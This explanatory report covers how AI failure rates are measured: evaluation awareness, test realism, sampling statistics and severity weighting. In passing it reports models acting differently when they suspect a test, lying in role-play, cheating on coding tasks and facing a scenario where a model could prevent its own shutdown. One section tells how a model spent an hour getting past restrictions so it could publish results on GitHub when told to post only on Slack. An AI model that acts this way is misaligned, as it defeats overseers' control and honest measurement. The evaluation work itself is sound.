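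Comparing models released at about the same time would reduce the effect of general progress. An experiment could go further by training a model to make fewer ordinary mistakes, without training it on high-stakes scenarios, and then rerunning those scenarios. If a general trait causes both kinds of failure, serious failures should become less common too.

Researchers could also train a model to behave well in ordinary conversation and badly in one rare situation, then test it. The model would probably rank well on a replay of 10,000 WildChat prompts, even if a general trait explains the results for the other 11 models.

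## Making test prompts look like real ones

An evaluation with the right mix of inputs can still give the wrong failure rate if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Reweighting can't correct this, so some evaluators try to make artificial tests that the model can't distinguish from real use.

Recognising a test can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude models misbehaved more when researchers reduced their evaluation awareness, whereas more realistic environments reduced measured sabotage in agents based on Google's Gemini models.

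### Detecting a test and mentioning one

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two main ways. They can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, which measures its ability to detect one, or count how often the model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test. Williams and colleagues did both with GPT-5.2, and also counted metagaming (any reasoning about tests or oversight). A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as real traffic or an evaluation. Monitoring models checked GPT-5.2's reasoning for metagaming and for unprompted mentions that it might be in a test.

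| Source of transcripts | Detector calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The detector's reasoning suggests that it identified the conventional tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions and requests to write a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came mostly from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

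The detector flagged replayed conversations about as often as real ones, so continuing a recorded conversation seems to avoid most signs of a test. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a replay before release, the new model continues an older model's conversations, and the older model's style could be a clue that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that 11.25% of the variation in models' estimates of whether a transcript was a test depended on which model had generated the deployment transcripts.

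A model's failure to mention an evaluation is weak evidence that a test looks real. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, GPT-5.2 never mentioned an evaluation, yet the detector recognised at least 99.6% of the transcripts from each. Nearly all the mentions came from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 43.68%, compared with under 2% in the other 14 tests combined.

Developers can still treat a model's spontaneous mentions of testing as a warning sign. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a language model called Beam mentions testing in safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). According to the report, a model that doesn't mention testing may still be aware of it.

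Other models can also detect tests, though less reliably than one might infer from the GPT-5.2 figures. An earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources measured this ability with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random test a higher suspicion score than a random real transcript. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best of nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts.

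*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six open models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. This is evidence that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but it doesn't show that the difference affects their replies.

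### Rewriting the prompts

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether making prompts look more like real messages changes how honestly models answer. The researchers started with 371 role-playing prompts, each with an honest and a deceptive reference answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five more conversational versions of each prompt, and the researchers kept the version that a probe scored as most like deployment. Six models answered both the originals and the rewrites, and a judge model labelled each answer honest, deceptive or a refusal.

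The paper reports that, on average, honest answers rose by 5.26 percentage points, deceptive answers fell by 12.40 and refusals rose by 6.38, all as shares of the 371 prompts. These figures contain an error. Every answer gets one of three labels, so the changes should add up to zero, but they add up to −0.76. For the model GPT OSS 120B, the paper lists 32 fewer deceptive answers but converts this to a fall of 26.7 points, when 32 out of 371 is 8.6 points. Recalculating from the counts gives an average fall in deception of about 9.4 points and a rise in refusals of about 4.1.

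A later version of the paper reports much larger changes for the same six models, with honesty up 12.6 points and deception down 25.5. The two versions also differ on what Claude Opus 4.1 did instead of deceiving. In the first, it refused 78 more prompts, while in the second it refused nine fewer and answered 117 more prompts honestly.

The rewriting also changed the task, which is a more basic problem. One original prompt casts the model as an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, then has the manager ask what happened. Claude invented a technical problem, as the character might. In the rewrite, a user describes the same situation and asks what to tell the manager, and Claude recommended honesty. A model could lie in a role-play and give honest advice without being aware of a test in either case, so the experiment can't separate the effect of realism from that of switching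 from acting to advising. A fairer comparison would be to rewrite the prompts as casual role-play, with the model still speaking as the employee.

Rewriting the prompts raised the share that the probe classified as deployment-like from 14.8% to 26.4%, so by that measure nearly three quarters of the rewrites were still unrealistic. Xiong and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are optimistic, but the models they tested were more deceptive on the original prompts, which would make the scores pessimistic.

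### Realistic messages in unrealistic conversations

Whole conversations are harder to make realistic than single prompts. In Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, one language model (the auditor) writes the user's messages, the system prompt and made-up tool results. Any of these can reveal that the conversation is a test.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured this with the realism win rate. A judge model compares an audit transcript with a real one, as in OpenAI's discriminator test. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit as more realistic, so the ideal is 50%.

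In a companion experiment, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried to make the auditor's messages more realistic. They had a model describe the opening messages of real WildChat conversations, then used the pairs to teach other models to write such messages from descriptions. They gave Petri's auditor one of these generators as a tool and ran 50 audits for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too readily. The realism win rate for first messages rose from 23% to 47%, which means they were close to indistinguishable from real ones. The win rate for whole transcripts did not improve.

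The judge's reasoning helps explain why. With the generator, it cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts instead of 21%, but it still often cited harmful subject matter and a story that developed too neatly. When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, its reasoning also often cited harmful content but rarely a neat story. Overly neat stories therefore seem to be a genuine flaw in the audits, which better planning of the conversation might fix, whereas harmful content makes real conversations look like tests to the judge too.

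Kissane and colleagues had more success with coding tasks. In tests for reward hacking, they gave the auditor real standing instructions, tool definitions and code to copy from, which raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic tests. This could mean that suspecting a test doesn't affect whether it cheats, or that the tests were still too easy to recognise. Kissane and colleagues suggest a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% sure whether it is being tested.

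Their method helped much less in a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near 0% with the real materials alone. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten scenario raised it to 19.3%.

*Improving Evaluation Realism* describes a more general approach. The auditor repeatedly revises each message using criticism from the model under test, then sends the version that model judges most realistic. This roughly tripled the win rate for three of the four models tested and halved spontaneous mentions of testing, though the win rates stayed below 50%. Scores for worrying behaviour rose slightly for two Claude models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5. The revised audits were also less overt and more gradual, so, as with the rewritten role-plays, some of the change may come from a different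 task rather than lower suspicion.

### How reliable is the realism win rate?

Other researchers tested the realism win rate in spring 2026 and found that the judge tended to favour whichever transcript came second. Moving an audit from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Claude Opus 4.5. Showing every pair in both orders balances out this bias.

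The second problem remains after balancing. When the judges rated each transcript on its own from 0 to 10, every real transcript had a higher average rating than every audit, which implies a win rate of 0% for the audits. In balanced pairs, the same audits won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. The judges could evidently recognise the audits, so the win rate from pairs made the audits look more realistic than they were.

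The experiment used only ten audits and ten real conversations. Separate ratings can also be wrong, as Kissane and colleagues found when Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests. The win rate may still be useful for comparing two versions of an audit if the judge is the same and the order is balanced, but a win rate of 32.8% isn't good evidence that a model would mistake a third of the audits for real use.

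### When dangerous content gives the test away

More realistic wording can't remove every sign of a test, because the subject of a prompt can also be a sign. Suppose a model handles a million conversations, of which 10,000 are tests. Half of the tests contain a dangerous request, but only one real conversation in 100,000 does. The model receives 5,000 dangerous requests from evaluators and about 10 from real users. Even if the test requests were word-for-word copies of real ones, a model that knew these proportions could be 99.8% sure that any dangerous request was a test.

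The evaluator could remove this clue by making dangerous requests as rare in the tests as they are in traffic, but 10,000 tests would then probably contain none. A test made up of dangerous inputs therefore can't fully match ordinary traffic.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, respond to this problem in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. If a task makes a model suspicious in a test, it should make the model equally suspicious in deployment, so the test result would still be a fair guide to what the model does when a real user makes that request.

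On this view, a dangerous test prompt needs to resemble real dangerous requests but doesn't need to resemble ordinary chat. Kissane and colleagues' results partly support this. When they had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts, it rated harmful WildChat conversations the least realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. An evaluator who measures realism only against harmless conversations will therefore rate a dangerous test as less realistic because of its subject, however well it imitates real misuse.

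Souly and colleagues built a detailed imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran it on tasks taken from their institute's real use of the product. When shown a test transcript and a real one, the best model identified the test only 62% of the time. But even in this environment, when the tasks gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, every model they tested judged the transcripts more test-like than real use. Sonnet 4.5 said unprompted that it might be in a test in 36.3% of these scenarios when it reasoned first, and in 26.5% when it didn't.

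By contrast, Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in only about 1% of its replies to the first messages of real harmful WildChat conversations. Single chat messages and long research tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that harmful content alone doesn't explain most of the mentions in the sabotage tests.

To match real dangerous requests, an evaluator would need a collection of them from the product being tested. It should include whole conversations, with the standing instructions and tool results, because the structure of a conversation can reveal that it is a test even when its messages are realistic. It should also include both requests that the model refused and requests that the developer's filters missed, or the tests would imitate only misuse that is easy to catch. OpenAI's hard prompts meet part of this need, but they include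 only conversations in which earlier models had failed. Kissane and colleagues had only ten harmful WildChat conversations in their comparison set.

For some dangers, no collection of real cases can exist yet. Souly and colleagues note that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in deployment. An evaluator can copy the software and the ordinary parts of the work, but has no real cases to compare the dangerous part with.

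## Why a representative sample misses rare dangerous inputs

An evaluator could avoid writing dangerous prompts by drawing a sample of real conversations large enough to include some dangerous ones. For very rare failures, the sample would have to be enormous. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations and the evaluator draws n of them independently, the chance of seeing it at least once is

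1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A model that handled a billion conversations a day would produce that failure about 100 times daily.

| Failure rate | Chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Failures per day at a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
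| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 30 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 300 million | 10 |

Generating more replies to each conversation helps find rare outputs but not rare inputs. Suppose the evaluator generates 100 replies to each of a million conversations. If the failure is a rare response to ordinary messages, the 100 million replies will almost certainly include it. But if the failure comes from an input that arrives once in 10 million conversations, the sample still has only about a 10% chance of containing that input.

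### The rule of three

When a sample contains no failures, the same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of one million conversations contains no failures, the rule of three in statistics puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about three in a million. That limit is 30 times the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

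Drug companies use the rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that not seeing a side effect in a trial doesn't show that the drug never causes it. Regulators also have companies use 3/n to assign a frequency to some side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, which can make those side effects look more common than they are. Similarly, if an AI model is tested on 1,000 prompts with no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%, but the true rate could be far lower.

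### OpenAI's limit for finding new kinds of failure

Williams and colleagues used a stricter version of this calculation for GPT-5.4. They registered a prediction that the model's ChatGPT traffic would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a certain rate, which they called the detectable-incidence threshold. For a sample of about 700,000, the threshold was 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. If a sample of that size contained no cases, the rule of three would give a limit of 1 in 233,000.

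The threshold is higher because they required at least ten occurrences of a new failure before counting on the audit to find it. A failure with an expected count of ten would fall short of ten almost half of the time. For a 95% chance of reaching ten, the expected count has to be about 15.7, which corresponds to 2.2 per 100,000. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. Each kind could therefore have only a 0.5% chance of falling short, which raises the expected count to 20:

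20 / 700,000 = 0.00286%

At a billion replies a day, a new failure just below this threshold would occur more than 28,000 times daily.

The 700,000 conversations came from GPT-5.4's own deployment, so the threshold describes what OpenAI could find after release. The pre-release forecasts seem to be based on about 200,000 replays. Under the same rules, a sample of that size would give a threshold of 1 in 10,000 (20 / 200,000). OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replays would contain one case on average, and none about 37% of the time.

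The threshold also assumes that the audit finds every new kind of failure that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence for this is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which was relatively common. If the audit recognised only one case in five, the sample would need to contain about 50 cases for it to recognise ten, and the threshold would rise to about 0.014%. If it couldn't recognise a kind of failure at all, for example because the model's reasoning gave no sign that it was lying, a larger sample wouldn't help. Medical trials have the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied.

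Williams and colleagues write that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling dangerous conversations more heavily and correcting for the bias. OpenAI describes replay as a complement to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures).

### How much a clean result proves

The rule of three shows which failure rates a clean result makes implausible. Kaur instead calculates how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs, by comparing two possible rates: a worrying one, a, and an acceptable one, b. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result at the worrying rate divided by its chance at the acceptable rate:

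likelihood ratio = [(1 − a) / (1 − b)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the worrying rate by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

Suppose a failure rate of 0.1% is worrying, a rate of 0.05% is acceptable, and a model produces no failures on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. The chance of that result is 59% at the worrying rate and 77% at the acceptable one, a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the worrying one from 50% to about 44%.

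The same clean result on 520 prompts is much stronger evidence about common failures. If the worrying rate is 1% and the alternative is 0.5%, this result lowers the odds of the worrying rate by a factor of about 14. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. But when failures are rare, finding one is more informative than finding none. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, a single failure in 520 prompts almost doubles the odds of the worrying rate, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%.

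If the worrying rate a is small and the acceptable rate is half of it, a clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by about e^(−n × a / 2). Kaur counts a clean result as informative if it at least halves those odds, which requires a to be at least 2 × ln 2 / n, or about 1.4 in 100,000 for 100,000 prompts.

This boundary is partly a convention. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, just below the boundary, the ratio is 0.61, which is still some evidence. The boundary also depends on the rates being compared. If the acceptable rate were zero, it would fall to about 0.7 in 100,000. But neither choice makes much difference for a failure that occurs once in 10 million prompts, because 100,000 clean prompts give a ratio of about 0.995 when the alternative is half that rate.

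### Testing the assumptions behind the bound

The bound assumes that each prompt is an independent trial. Benchmark prompts often come in families with similar wording, so a model that handles one prompt safely will probably handle the rest of its family safely too. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and 520 prompts are worth about 274. The likelihood ratio in the first example then weakens from 0.77 to about 0.87. Kaur notes that this correction is only approximate, but clustering always makes a clean result less informative.

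Messages in real traffic also cluster. A large random sample of one month's messages can give a good estimate of that month's failure rate, but if three people sent all of the dangerous requests, the next month might have none or ten times as many.

Adaptive testing also breaks the assumption that trials are independent, because the tester learns from each reply. Kaur says to count the whole campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. In a hypothetical example, a campaign has a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against a safe one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus safe is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. A fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide that much evidence about a 0.1% failure rate.

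A skilled search can therefore do far better than a random sample, but the evaluator has to know both chances of success. Measuring the first requires a model already known to be unsafe, and the result may not apply to a model that behaves better when an input looks like a test.

The bound also assumes a fixed scoring rule, because the rule determines how common failures are. Suppose a model gives complete instructions for a weapon once in a million replies, but gives partial instructions once in 10,000. If the grader counts only complete instructions as failures, 100,000 clean replies are weak evidence, because they are about 0.95 times as likely at that failure rate as at half of it. If the grader also counts partial instructions, the corresponding ratio is about 0.007.

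The broader rule provides strong evidence about partial instructions, but to draw a conclusion about complete ones, the evaluator also has to know how the two are related. Methods that extrapolate from less extreme results rely on a similar relationship.

A broader rule can also produce more false alarms. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a million replies will yield about 100 false alarms. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies has only about a 10% chance of appearing in that million, and even if it did, someone would have to check every flag to find it.

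### When replayed traffic found what curated prompts missed

The best evidence for representative sampling comes from results on extremism, one of the rarest failures that Williams and colleagues tracked. OpenAI's curated hard prompts produced no failures in this category, while replayed traffic correctly predicted whether failures would rise or fall in all three model changes.

Each prediction rests on only a few cases. The published replay rates include a standard adjustment that adds half a case to the count, so that a count of zero doesn't give a rate of zero:

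rate = (cases + 0.5) / (replies + 1)

With about 200,000 replies, one case gives a rate of 0.75 per 100,000, two give 1.25 and three give 1.75. The paper doesn't list the counts, so those below are estimates based on the published rates and rounded sample sizes.

| Change of model | Replay rate per 100,000 | Implied cases | Real rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 1 → 2 | 0.1 → 2.0 |
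| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 1.9 → 1.3 | 3 → 2 | 2.0 → 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 1 → 2 | 0.8 → 4.6 |

All three predictions depend on a difference of one reply. The cases split between the two models one to two or two to three, which is as close to "no change" as totals of three and five allow. Guessing up or down at random would also get all three predictions right one time in eight.

The predicted sizes were also poor. At GPT-5.4's real rate of 4.6 per 100,000, 200,000 replies would contain about nine cases. The probability of seeing two or fewer is about 0.5%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the low forecast. The replay software or a change in users' conversations presumably contributed.

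Still, the replays contained some extremist replies and the curated set contained none, which shows that a set of difficult prompts can miss rare failures. Even one real example can show a developer what kind of conversation causes a problem and give testers something to build on. But extremism occurred roughly once in 100,000 replies in these replays, about 100 times as often as a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Finding extremism in a sample of 200,000 replies is no reason to expect the rarer failure to appear in a sample of that size.

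### What a larger sample still leaves out

All of these calculations apply only to the traffic from which the evaluator draws the sample. Williams and colleagues excluded several kinds of traffic:

- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in the user's history
- OpenAI employees' conversations
- ChatGPT Enterprise accounts
- requests through the API, the interface that lets other software use a model
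- conversations in Codex, the coding agent
- conversations with file attachments
- conversations of users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models

People may use these channels differently. For example, someone who wants help with a crime might prefer a Temporary Chat. A file can contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the model that reads it, and a sample without attachments can't include these attacks. As with reweighting, if the sample excludes even 1% of traffic, the overall failure rate could be 1% or more, however large the sample is.

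The researchers left out attachments because their software couldn't process them, and better software could presumably close that gap. Including the conversations of people who have refused to share their data would be harder.

Users also adapt to a new model and may bring it different requests once they discover what it can do, which OpenAI calls a major concern. Misuse can change especially quickly. If someone posts a wording online that defeats the new model's safeguards, thousands of people could use it within a week, though even a complete record of the previous month's conversations might not contain it.

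New abilities create another gap, because old conversations may never give a model the chance to use them. Williams and colleagues warn that even deliberately oversampling dangerous conversations would not be enough in this case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of this general kind in a model trained to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the model showed unwanted behaviour that existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

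In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions that should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the tests that missed these failures included replayed traffic, so the episode isn't direct evidence that replay failed. But replay could easily miss such behaviour. If older models give up after a few minutes, users will have little reason to give them tasks that take days, so the recorded traffic will contain few such tasks.

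Replay was useful once OpenAI knew about the failures. The company rebuilt a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

### Weighing failures by severity

A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies matters little unless it is very harmful. Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying each failure's rate by its severity to account for this.

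Suppose each fabricated fact does one unit of harm. At GPT-5.4's rate of about 322 per 100,000, the fabricated facts in ten million replies would do about 32,000 units of harm. Suppose one of those replies also helps somebody carry out a serious attack, which does a million units of harm. That reply would account for about 97% of the total. Counting failures without weighting them by harm would make it seem negligible, just as the weighted rate made the dangerous prompts seem negligible in the earlier example.

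The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed severity. If the attack did 10,000 units of harm instead of a million, the single reply would account for only 24% of the total, and fabricated facts would look like the bigger problem.

Severity weighting doesn't make a random sample more likely to include the dangerous reply either. In a sample of one million, the evaluator would see no dangerous reply about 90% of the time and would estimate its harm as zero. If one did appear, the estimated rate would be 1 in a million, ten times too high. The estimates would average out correctly over many samples, but nearly every one would be badly wrong.

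Severity estimates are also hard to defend. Of the 36 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues found to distinguish levels of severity, only 14 have a scale with a principled justification. Others use scales based on their creators' judgement or a language model's ratings, or scales with no stated reason. In their test of chatbots' replies to teenagers, Yu and colleagues used a clinical scale with four levels and asked experts to turn the levels into numbers. The result was 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so a problem at the top level counts ten times as much as one at the second. Other experts could reasonably choose different numbers.

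Even harms with a price are difficult to pin down. Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly legal cost of copyright failures by GPT-4 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, on a medium-sized platform. They multiply five rough figures:

- a failure rate of 0.6% on a benchmark
- relevant requests making up about 1% of queries
- a 0.2% chance that a failure leads to legal action
- 3.6 million queries a year
- typical damages of $31,591

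The product is about $14,000 a year. Using the high-end damages figure of $2.9 million instead of the typical one raises it to about $1.25 million, roughly 90 times as much, even though the model's behaviour and the number of requests haven't changed.

For harms without a price, people may disagree about what counts as harm. Yu and colleagues point out that demographic groups sometimes give systematically different ratings to the same scenario. They argue that evaluators should treat this disagreement as information about whose values a benchmark reflects, rather than average it away as noise.

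Kaur uses severity differently, to decide how much evidence to require before release. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and begins with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator should then require a likelihood ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes about 92,000 independent prompts with no failures when distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that rate. For a rate of 1 in 10 million, it takes about 92 million.

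The factor of 100 is also open to dispute, but it matters less because the required number of prompts grows only with its logarithm. A regulator who chose a factor of 10,000 would need twice as many prompts, about 184 million.

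## Sampling dangerous inputs on purpose and correcting for it

In a uniform sample of traffic, nearly every reply the evaluator grades answers a harmless message. Stratified sampling lets the evaluator grade far more of the messages that look dangerous and then correct for having done so. It takes four steps:

1. Run a cheap risk score over a large body of recorded messages and sort them into strata by score.
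2. Count what share of the traffic each stratum makes up.
3. Draw messages at random within each stratum, taking many more from the high-risk ones than their share would give, then have the new model reply and grade the replies.
4. Multiply each stratum's failure rate by its share and add up the results.

The score must take little compute because the evaluator runs it on every message. Grading takes much more. Williams and colleagues, for example, had GPT-5 Thinking grade each reply at high reasoning effort.

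If stratum h makes up a share W_h of traffic, and the evaluator finds k_h failures in n_h graded replies, the estimate is

estimated rate = Σ W_h × (k_h / n_h)

This is the same weighted sum that gave 0.218% for the 1,000 invented prompts. But here the messages in each stratum are a random sample of real ones, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume that invented prompts are typical.

The importance weights are also easier to get, because the evaluator set each message's chance of selection and can calculate the weights exactly, without training a classifier to estimate them. Kimura and Hino give a message's weight in a deliberately skewed sample as the average chance of selection divided by that message's own chance. The overlap condition still applies, so the weights can't correct OpenAI's hard prompts, which leave out every conversation that earlier models handled well.

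### A worked example

Suppose one message in 100,000 is dangerous and the model fails on 10% of those. A uniform sample of a million messages would then contain about 10 dangerous messages and one failure.

Now suppose the evaluator grades replies to 1,000 dangerous messages and finds 100 failures. The failure rate in that stratum is 10%, with a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) = 0.0095

or about 1 percentage point. That is a relative error of about 9.5%.

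To get the rate in traffic, the evaluator must multiply this by the stratum's share. If the only evidence about the share is the 10 dangerous messages in the uniform sample, its relative error is about 1/√10, or 32%. Relative errors of independent factors combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.32² + 0.095²) = 0.33

The share accounts for over 90% of the variance. Even if the evaluator graded a million dangerous messages, the final estimate would still be uncertain by about 32%.

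The remedy is to score more traffic rather than grade more replies. If one message in 100,000 is dangerous, finding 1,000 real dangerous messages already requires searching about 100 million. An evaluator who scores all of those and counts the dangerous ones will know their share of traffic to within about 3%, which reduces the overall error to about 10%. The 32% error applies when the dangerous messages came from somewhere else, such as an archive of abuse reports. Those messages may also differ from the dangerous messages in ordinary traffic, which would make the 10% failure rate wrong too.

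### Dividing the grading budget

When the shares are known, the variance of the estimate is

variance = Σ W_h² × f_h × (1 − f_h) / n_h

where f_h is the true failure rate in stratum h. For a fixed total number of grades, the variance is lowest when

n_h is proportional to W_h × √(f_h × (1 − f_h))

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. One more grade in a stratum reduces the variance by about W_h² × f_h × (1 − f_h) / n_h². The best allocation makes this reduction equal across strata, because otherwise the evaluator could improve the estimate by moving a grade to a stratum where it reduces the variance more. If grades cost more in some strata, the evaluator also divides each n_h by the square root of that stratum's cost per grade.

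Neyman allocation minimises the error in the estimate of the overall failure rate, which may not be what a safety evaluator cares about. Suppose the budget is 100,000 grades, and the model also fails, less seriously, on 0.02% of ordinary messages. The overall rate is then about 20 per 100,000 messages.

| How the evaluator divides the grades | Dangerous messages graded | Standard error, dangerous stratum | Standard error, overall rate |
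|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 1 | 30 points | 4.5 per 100,000 |
| Neyman allocation | 21 | 6.5 points | 4.5 per 100,000 |
| A fixed 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 points | 4.5 per 100,000 |
| Neyman, with dangerous failures counted as 10,000 times worse | 68,000 | 0.1 points | 7.9 per 100,000 |

Neyman allocation gives the dangerous stratum 21 times as many grades as proportional allocation would, but 21 replies are still too few to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 20% one. Grading 1,000 dangerous messages instead raises the error in the overall rate by only about half a percent. The allocation in the last row, which multiplies each stratum's term by the severity of its failures, would require 68,000 dangerous messages. The evaluator would have to find these among almost seven billion messages.

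The rule also depends on failure rates, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. They can be estimated from a small pilot study or from the previous model's rates. But if a stratum has no failures in the pilot, the rule assigns it no grades, so it is safer to set a minimum number of grades for every stratum.

### When the risk score is wrong

False alarms from the risk score don't bias the estimate. If the score flags every dangerous message but also one in 1,000 harmless ones, only about 1% of the flagged stratum is dangerous, and the failure rate there is about 0.1% instead of 10%. The stratum is also about 100 times larger, so multiplying its share of traffic by its failure rate still gives one failure per million messages. The estimate is less precise, though, because grading 1,000 flagged messages would now find about one failure instead of 100. A second, more careful score on the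 flagged messages could recover most of the lost precision.

Missed messages are a much bigger problem. Suppose the score misses half of the dangerous messages and the model fails on 40% of those, perhaps because wording that gets past a filter also tends to get past the model's safeguards. The flagged messages would produce 0.5 failures per million and the missed ones 2 per million, so an estimate from the flagged stratum alone would be one-fifth of the true rate.

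The missed messages belong to the ordinary stratum, so its sample accounts for these failures in principle, but that sample is nearly always too small. If the evaluator grades replies to 100,000 ordinary messages and finds no serious failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 30 failures per million. The flagged stratum contributes about 1 per million, so nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from messages that the score did not flag. Reducing the limit to 1 per million would take three million replies with no serious failures. Oversampling can therefore measure a known danger with relatively few replies, but it hardly reduces the number needed to rule out an unknown one.

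Some kinds of input have no past traffic to sample from, such as requests that use a tool the model has just gained. An evaluator can still write test cases and measure how often the model fails on them, but has to guess what share of deployment traffic such inputs will make up. The evaluator should therefore state the result conditionally, as in "ten failures per million messages if one message in 100,000 is of this kind".

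### Searching for failures when input probabilities are known

A risk score covers only the dangers that someone thought to score. An alternative is to search for inputs that make the model fail and then estimate how common they are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this on a problem small enough that the answers could be checked.

They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random text, including strings of hexadecimal digits, English words in random order and fragments of Python code. Each model read a text and output the single token it considered most likely to come next. The task was to estimate how often a random text would make the model output a particular rare token. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion texts per source to find the true rates, then picked 256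 tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. (The rarest of these would have appeared only about four times, so even the "true" rates were rough at that end.)

Each method could run the model just 65,536 times. Random sampling would usually produce no examples of even the most common target token. Wu and Hilton's two search methods look for texts that produce the token:

- **Independent token gradient importance sampling** measures how much each possible token, at each position, pushes the model towards the target. It makes the helpful tokens more common, draws new texts and repeats.
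- **Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling** changes one token at a time and favours changes that bring the target closer. It can find combinations that only work together, such as a text whose last two tokens are the same.

Both methods then apply importance weights, so a text that the search made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a success.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true rate p to the estimate q:

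loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

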